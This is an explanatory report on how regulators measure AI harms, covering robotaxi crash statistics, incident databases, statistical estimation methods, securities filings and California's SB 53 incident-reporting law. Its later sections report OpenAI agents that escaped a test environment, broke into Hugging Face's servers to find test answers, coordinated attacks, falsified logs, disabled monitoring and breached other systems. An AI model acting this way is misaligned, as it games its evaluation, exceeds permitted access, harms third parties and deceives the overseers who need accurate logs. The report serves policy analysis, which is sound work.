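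Companies nevertheless publish rankings of their own. A letter to NHTSA from two senators, released by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), lists problems with Tesla's claim that FSD is several times safer than human driving, including three choices that favour Tesla. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an air bag, but it compared them with national figures for the broader category of crashes after which a vehicle was towed. It compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. It also counted a crash as involving FSD only if the system had been active within five seconds of the impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds.

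Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a more careful comparison. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, it found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The calculation is

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's injury crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' injury crashes per mile)

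A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers must use human drivers on similar roads. City streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, so a national average that includes motorways would make a city robotaxi look worse than it is. In its published research, Waymo has built its human benchmark from crashes and mileage in the areas where it operates.

The benchmark must also account for crashes that people never report. Blincoe and colleagues estimated in a 2023 study for NHTSA that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. A driverless car records its collisions automatically, so an uncorrected comparison would be unfair to Waymo. Waymo's earlier studies corrected the benchmark for missing injury crashes. If the 82% figure includes the same correction, removing it would lower the reduction to about 74% (0.18 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.26).

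Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports, and its own staff did the analysis. But its reported injury rate is so far below the human rate that modest errors would not close the gap. Waymo would have to be leaving out more than four in five of its injury crashes, or reporting more than five times the miles it drove, for its true rate to equal the human one. It would be hard to keep hiding that many crashes when passengers, other drivers, police and hospitals all know about them. The exact percentage difference is less certain, because it depends on how Waymo chose the benchmark and on whether its routes are as difficult as those of the human drivers.

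An average over 270 million miles can also hide a dangerous software update or a problem in one city. It is weak evidence about deaths, too. With human drivers, the United States has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected over the distance Waymo has covered, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

### Insurance claims as a second record

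Insurance claims offer a partly independent check on crash reports, because the people who file them want compensation and have no reason to protect the company. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with the reinsurer Swiss Re's data on privately owned cars. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. When the comparison was limited to recent models, to remove the advantage of a newer car, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

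The study supports Waymo's crash figures, but some of its authors worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The injury result is based on only two claims. Liability claims also differ from crash counts because they mostly leave out collisions that were clearly someone else's fault.

Regulators could also use insurance claims to estimate a company's reporting rate, by checking what share of the insured crashes that met the federal reporting threshold appears in its reports. This would work best for driverless cars, because the software was certainly driving. For a Level 2 car, the insurer may know that a crash happened but not whether the driver-assistance system was on, and the best record of that is usually the carmaker's own data.

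## Public databases of AI incidents

Insurance claims give regulators a second record of car crashes, but most harms from AI leave no claim or police report. The closest thing to an outside record of these harms is press coverage, which two public databases compile into lists of incidents. AI companies do not control either list, so a regulator can use them to check compliance data. But journalists and editors also select cases, and their selection can mislead a regulator as badly as a company's failure to report incidents.

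### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), public since 2020, depends on people who send in sources, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The database then held 1,460 incidents, up from the little over 750 that *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports for September 2024.

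Human editors decide what to include, looking for specific events in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI (*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Editors need at least one adequate source, but they do not establish whether an allegation is true. If a lawsuit follows an incident, they add the lawsuit to the incident's existing record.

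The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. The OECD monitor therefore classifies a near miss as a hazard, whereas the AI Incident Database (AIID) counts it as an incident.

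The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. It is larger partly because it searches the news every day and partly because it counts some events more than once. It collects articles about an event for only four days, so it may record a lawsuit filed months later as a second incident.

The two lists can differ greatly in their coverage of a single topic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, only 47 from the AIID, and the rest from a third database, AIAAIC.

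### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to reach a public database. The examples in the table follow an imaginary bank whose software unfairly rejects loan applications.

| Filter | What has to happen | How a case can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | Applicants never learn that similar people got loans |
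| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | Applicants blame the branch manager |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The bank deletes its logs |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A settlement forbids the applicant to talk |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the case |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A study finds a pattern but no specific event |

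Losses multiply across the six filters, so two equally common harms can produce very different numbers of records even if no single filter is extreme. If 80% of cases of one harm pass each filter, 0.8⁶, or about 26%, reach the database. If 50% of cases of the other pass each filter, only 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, do. If each harm happens 1,000 times, the database would hold about 262 records of the first and 16 of the second, a more than sixteenfold difference.

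The filters favour sudden, dramatic harms to people who speak English and can attract attention. A shocking answer from a US chatbot can spread online within hours, and a fatal robotaxi crash prompts an investigation. Bias cases that reach court have a moderate chance of inclusion. Slow and diffuse harms tend to go unrecorded, especially when they affect poor or remote communities. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world that penalises people in certain postcodes. The lender eventually replaces the model, but nobody has identified the problem.

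Even a well-documented harm can be left out of the AI Incident Database's (AIID) incident count if it does not meet the database's definition of an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called that definition "eventy" and described a backlog of material that did not meet it, which the database files separately as "issues". A survey showing that an algorithm had harmed thousands of people might therefore not count as an incident, even though a single viral screenshot could.

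### Separating harm from exposure

As with companies' own reports, a rising incident count may reflect wider use of AI or fuller press coverage rather than more dangerous systems. The OECD notes that incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring the share adjusts for some of the growth in press interest, but it would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about other AI topics, such as companies' stock prices.

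Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate trends in both harm and exposure. They begin with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then divide harm by exposure in each period to see whether the activity has become more dangerous, and classify the result as one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
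|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue the current approach |

The method uses a direct source if one exists, such as official crash reports, and otherwise combines partial sources. If even a rough estimate is impossible, it relies on expert judgment. It gives no result if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, if the experts cannot agree, or if the data cannot show whether harm or exposure grew faster.

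Wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition are one such case. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two a year from 2022 to 2024, but nobody systematically counts how often state and local police use the technology. A regulator that abstains at least avoids treating missing data as evidence of safety.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

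The databases were little help. A language model found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2025 incidents involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, mostly because two records described whole groups of users or chatbots. Matches in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

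The researchers therefore turned to other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers inferred from the company's test results that ChatGPT responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to estimates of the number of US users of all the main chatbots.

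The estimated number of relevant conversations tripled, from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. This decline in the share is the mitigating trajectory.

To allow for error, they ran simulations in which the harm estimates could typically be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. With these inputs, the risk per conversation fell in roughly 82% of simulations and rose in 14%. The method counts only the difference, about 68%, as support for any trajectory. It gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, and left 31.6% unclassifiable.

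The main weakness, which these weights do not capture, is that the result depends on data from OpenAI. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses, so the number of conversations largely cancels out when they divide harm by exposure. This leaves the share of bad responses, which comes from OpenAI. The researchers assumed that this share stayed at 60% for the first 19 months, so the whole improvement depends on the company's test results for the models it used from August 2025. A regulator therefore could not use this method to avoid relying on company data.

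The tests also used deliberately challenging conversations, so the 60% figure may be too high for ordinary ones. OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, which makes it riskier to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way.

### When biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend is more reliable than a level because stable biases cancel out. The arithmetic is right:

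recorded change = real change × (later reporting rate ÷ earlier reporting rate)

Twice as many records in a database means twice as many harms only if the database captures the same share of harms in both years. If it captures 2% in the first year and 4% in the second, the records double even though the number of harms stays the same.

The reporting rate often changes. The OECD introduced its current classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases to match. Until it finishes, differences between 2024 and 2025 may partly reflect the change of method. Mengesha and colleagues found that recorded breaches from cyberattacks on large financial firms had fallen from 117 to 50 in one industry dataset, while breaches across the whole sector had risen. They attributed the fall mainly to noise and to changes in the set of organisations supplying data, and declined to classify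 the trend.

They were less cautious about self-driving cars. Crashes in the federal data rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and they gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%. But NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025. If this removed 30% of crashes from the data for half the year, as it would for the imaginary fleet described earlier, the full 2025 count would have been about 1,200, or 6.4 crashes per million miles, which is still lower than in 2024 but by a smaller margin.

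A regulator can test any trend by calculating how far the reporting rate would have to move to reverse it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, combined AIID incidents, lawsuits and companies' enforcement data into an index of incidents. Between 2023 and 2025, this index grew 3.8-fold while the report's index of AI use grew 19-fold, so recorded incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The true rate could have stayed the same only if the share of incidents that reached the data also fell by about 80%.

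That would be a large change, but Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AIID is growing, because individual AI failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. The result also depends on the data used. When they compared OpenAI's content-moderation actions with the number of ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025, the ratio fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have kept the ratio high, since a company that looks harder for violations finds more of them.

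### Incidents compared with securities filings

Public databases can also show what companies leave out of their own reports. Companies that sell shares to the US public must disclose, in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared these filings with recorded AI incidents.

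The researchers merged the AIID, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC into a list of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' statements about AI risk into the same 24 types, and human coders checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed an annual report beforehand and another regular report afterwards, so the researchers could see whether it had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, after it, or not at all.

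In half of the cases (950), the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. In 44.5% it disclosed the risk type both before and after, and in 5.2% only afterwards. Companies reported the incident itself in 1.7% of cases.

Coverage varied widely by type of harm. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. When Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die, Alphabet's filings already covered that kind of risk, but they did not cover the kind of harm caused when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

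Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 1% of the harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether this could be because companies list some risks more often than others, regardless of which incidents they have. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, and the share disclosed beforehand rose to 29%.

The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A company can improve on this measure by adding a general warning about AI, so the decline does not necessarily mean that disclosure became more informative. After 88% of the incidents whose risk a company had already disclosed, the company left the wording unchanged or made only unspecific edits. Allmendinger and colleagues point to a precedent in cybersecurity, where SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to list the risk regardless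 of their exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer breaches.

The 50% figure does not mean that companies illegally concealed half of their incidents. Companies have to report only what matters to investors, and one failure may be trivial to a company of Alphabet's size. The researchers could not observe what each incident cost the company, so they could not separate harms that cost the company little from expensive ones it kept quiet.

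The study also matched generously, counting any mention of the right type of risk. Even if a warning about any AI harm were enough, 26% of incidents would remain uncovered. The sample excludes companies that do not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Because the incidents come mostly from the news, harms the press missed are absent from both sides of the comparison.

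### Bounds on an unknown rate

A regulator that does not know the reporting rate can still work out a range for the harm rate. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend a technique by the economist Charles Manski for use with incident databases. Instead of guessing one value for the missing data, the analyst calculates the result under every value that seems possible. In its simplest form, if at most a share *u* of harms goes unreported,

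reports ÷ exposure ≤ harm rate ≤ reports ÷ (exposure × (1 − *u*))

A regulator might compare two hiring tools, each with 1,000 deployments, where the first has 40 reported harms and the second has 20. If at most half of all harms go unreported, the first tool's harm rate is between 4% and 8% and the second's is between 2% and 4%, so the first is at least as harmful as the second. If up to 60% go unreported, the ranges become 4% to 10% and 2% to 5%. These ranges overlap, so the regulator cannot tell which tool is worse, even though the first has twice as many reports.

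The limit on *u* has to come from outside the database, for example from a random sample of deployments. This limit can be very high. Mengesha and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, there would be about 21 victims for every complaint.

The databases set a minimum for harm only if each record describes a real and separate event. Mengesha and colleagues call them a "hard lower bound", but the AIID includes unproven allegations, and the 77 matches from their own search of the OECD monitor came down to three individual cases.

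### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture, a technique that biologists use to count animals, can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from two lists:

estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

Suppose list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 30 appear on both. List B contains 15% of the incidents on list A. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, there are 1,000 incidents in total (150 / 0.15).

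This works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, which breaks that condition. Suppose there are 1,000 harms and the press covers 300 of them. One database includes 180 of those 300, and the other includes 150. If inclusion in one is independent of inclusion in the other among the harms covered, 90 harms will appear in both. The formula then gives 180 × 150 ÷ 90 = 300, which is the number of harms in the news and leaves out the other 700.

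Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the analyst recognised only 45 of the 90 shared cases, perhaps because the databases used different titles or dates, the estimate would double to 600. This would be closer to the true number only because the two errors partly offset each other.

A better pair would combine a news database with a source that does not depend on the press, such as hospital records or complaints to a consumer agency. Even then, some people may be unlikely to appear in either source. For example, someone who never learns that an algorithm rejected their application will not complain or call a journalist.

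### What a regulator can infer

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. A regulator can use the databases to find failures that its reporting forms do not cover and to choose cases to investigate. It can also check whether a company reported a publicly documented event that met a legal reporting threshold. California, for example, now requires such reports from frontier AI developers. If a report were missing, the regulator would have a specific question to ask, as regulators did about the missing video footage in the Cruise case.

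A regulator should not rank companies by their number of incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure, and note that a high count may simply reflect a wide range of products. Counts can also change when editors merge duplicate company names, and a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes completely. An absence of records is not evidence of safety, especially in countries and industries that get little press coverage.

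The databases are also poor evidence of causes. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, sends private files to a stranger, a news story may establish that the files leaked but not whether the cause was malicious instructions hidden in a web page, a faulty security filter or a misunderstood request. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explain that investigators need activity logs and details of the agent's tools to tell such causes apart. Public databases usually lack this information because it is sensitive, so a regulator that wants to know which safeguard to require has to get it from the company.

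## California's incident-reporting law and OpenAI's 2026 disclosures

The company that built an AI system usually holds the logs that explain why it failed. In September 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US law that requires frontier AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's servers. State officials concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in.

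### A law meant to produce evidence

Governments that regulate AI early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease this "evidence dilemma" by generating evidence for later policy. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

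The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. All of them must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of these four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changing or removing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
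2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
4. a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

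The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to disclose how it found the incident or how much work its models were doing at the time, so the state cannot calculate a harm rate from the reports.

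Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Both the incident reports and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but the penalty clause does not cover smaller developers.

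From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The yearly review therefore covers which companies have to report, but the law doesn't require anyone to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what they must report.

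According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the definition of an incident in response to opponents' concerns, limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm. They also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack in an environment meant to be isolated. The models got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies spoke.

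The news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law's text supports this for the first three parts of the definition. Nobody reported a death or an injury, which rules out the first and third parts, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models. The second part comes closer because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but no public account put the damage near $1 billion.

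The fourth part is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require any harm. Falsifying a log looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation, but the law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. It is at least debatable whether the behaviour OpenAI meant to elicit included breaking out of the test to attack a real company. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law gives no measure of that risk, and the developer is the first to judge it.

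Snow also spoke before much of the evidence was public. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their account of the agents' behaviour in late August. A developer may amend a report if it learns more after filing, but there is no report to amend if it was never required to file one.

### OpenAI's request for a wider law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

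The duty to monitor may be the most useful part, because a company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Extending the law to unreleased models would achieve less by itself, because SB 53's incident definition doesn't exempt them and the reporting form already covers internal use. The Hugging Face incident stayed out of the state's data mainly because a reportable incident must involve death, injury or enormous damage.

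OpenAI's wording would remove that obstacle for break-ins at other companies, and the word "could" would make some near misses reportable. The wording would not cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because no third party would be involved. A regulator that adopted it unchanged would let a company set the reporting threshold to fit an event it had already disclosed.

Critics suspected other motives. The journalist Pranav Dixit pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI disliked parts of the request but welcomed its main point, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI did.

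### More cases, often late

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed another case, in which OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had been almost unused for a decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the case and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people instructed or intended (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

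The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already shared, whereas Hugging Face was a security incident. The distinction is reasonable, but it shows how much can depend on how a company labels an event. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and it refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026).

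OpenAI published six more cases in mid-September, the first under its new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The company had also notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*).

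The Australian government also experienced a delay, learning only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A shorter deadline would not necessarily have helped. SB 53's 15-day period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes three months to notice one can still report it on time. Some incidents also happen outside the developer's premises. In one case, an outside evaluator, Irregular, had mistakenly connected its testing environment to the internet, and a model attacked a real website that it appeared to treat as part of the test. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for the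 details.

These figures don't show whether OpenAI's agents were becoming more or less dangerous, partly because OpenAI chose which cases to publish. The company began its review after the Hugging Face attack and may have searched the preceding months most closely, which could partly explain the cluster in May and June. The 19 cases and the 100 notices also aren't directly comparable, because one case can affect many organisations.

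Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has met a duty to publish. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, OpenAI broke the law. The group could make the allegation using only OpenAI's commitments and website. Nobody outside government could check incident reports this way, because they are confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled the bill, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

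### The lawsuit and the penalty for candour

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which would make it a "public nuisance" under state law, and that it made deceptive promises about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

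OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement.

The complaint rests partly on material OpenAI had made public. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Other developers can see that material they publish voluntarily may be cited in a lawsuit.

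The suit is more than a punishment for candour, though. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, and a company that harms someone doesn't gain immunity by admitting it. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves the true extent of the risk unknown. The worry about candour applies best to the monitoring failures, which outsiders would probably never have discovered.

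Companies have especially little incentive to disclose events that fall below a reporting threshold, because they face no fine for staying silent. Under the model of self-reporting described earlier, a company that expects disclosure to bring a lawsuit or a stricter rule would never disclose such an event. OpenAI must have had other reasons to publish. It may have feared that someone else would publish first, as happened with the wiki.

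SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, but this offers developers limited reassurance because nothing in the law prevents the attorney general from using a report in a case against the company that filed it. California could reduce penalties for incidents that a developer reports promptly, as the EPA does under its Audit Policy, while leaving the developer liable for the harm.

Even without lawsuits, a company that searches harder for incidents and publishes more of them can appear more dangerous than one that reports nothing. The table compares two hypothetical developers whose agents carry out the same number of tasks.

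| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Incidents it notices | 40 | 10 |
| Incidents it publishes | 20 | 2 |

A's published reports make it look ten times as dangerous as B, although A has half as many incidents. If a law made both companies report everything they noticed, A would still look four times as dangerous. The regulator also needs to know what share of incidents each company notices. It could stage harmless test incidents and count how many the company's monitoring catches. If A caught 80% and B 10%, the regulator could estimate 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 incidents at A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 at B. These estimates would be too low if the staged incidents were easier to spot than real ones, which they may be.

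### Should near misses count?

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A narrow threshold means fewer reports, so a small office can read each one closely and developers spend less time on paperwork. It is also easier to establish that someone died or was injured than that an incident "could have caused harm." A vague duty backed by heavy fines might lead developers to file defensive reports, as banks do.

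A regulator learns very little from events that almost never happen. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is either 1% a year or 10% a year, and the regulator considers the two equally likely. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance in the first case and 90% in the second. After such a year, the regulator should raise its confidence in the 1% figure from 50% to only 52%.

Now suppose there are 100 serious near misses for every catastrophe. The regulator would expect about one near miss a year in the safer case and ten in the more dangerous one, so it could usually tell the two cases apart within a year. This works only if near misses and catastrophes have related causes and developers report near misses fully. California's self-driving car reports are a warning, since companies could improve their disengagement figures without making the cars safer.

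*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. SB 53 already requires reports of one kind of near miss, since deception of the developer counts even if nobody is hurt. The objection to reporting near misses is therefore mostly about which ones to include.

One workable rule would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. That is a question of fact, like whether an air bag went off, so the developer would not have to judge how catastrophic the event could have been. The rule would have covered the incidents at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. OpenAI's 19 published cases and its notices to 100 organisations suggest that a large developer would file dozens or perhaps hundreds of such reports a year, which a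 modest state staff could read. Developers could list lesser events, such as an agent ignoring an instruction, in a periodic summary that also gives the number of tasks performed. They already send the state summaries of internal-use risk, so they would not need a new channel.

### Rules in New York, Illinois and the EU

California's law has influenced the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models under its AI Act, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed specifies the deadlines.

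| Law | What triggers a report | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One of the four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, under a framework similar to California's | 72 hours; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety incidents, under a framework similar to California's | Applies from the start of 2027 |
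| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The EU's reporting triggers are broader than California's. A serious injury to one person can be enough, whatever the model did to cause it, and a serious cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack could plausibly have qualified under the EU rules. According to Fortune, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI sent it an incident report about the German wiki, although SB 53 required no such report. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

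OpenAI has said that there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment. This is partly true, since none of these laws was written for incidents like the 17,000 stray wiki posts. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it would meet the Californian and European rules, already included a process for identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally.

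### What California can learn from the first reports

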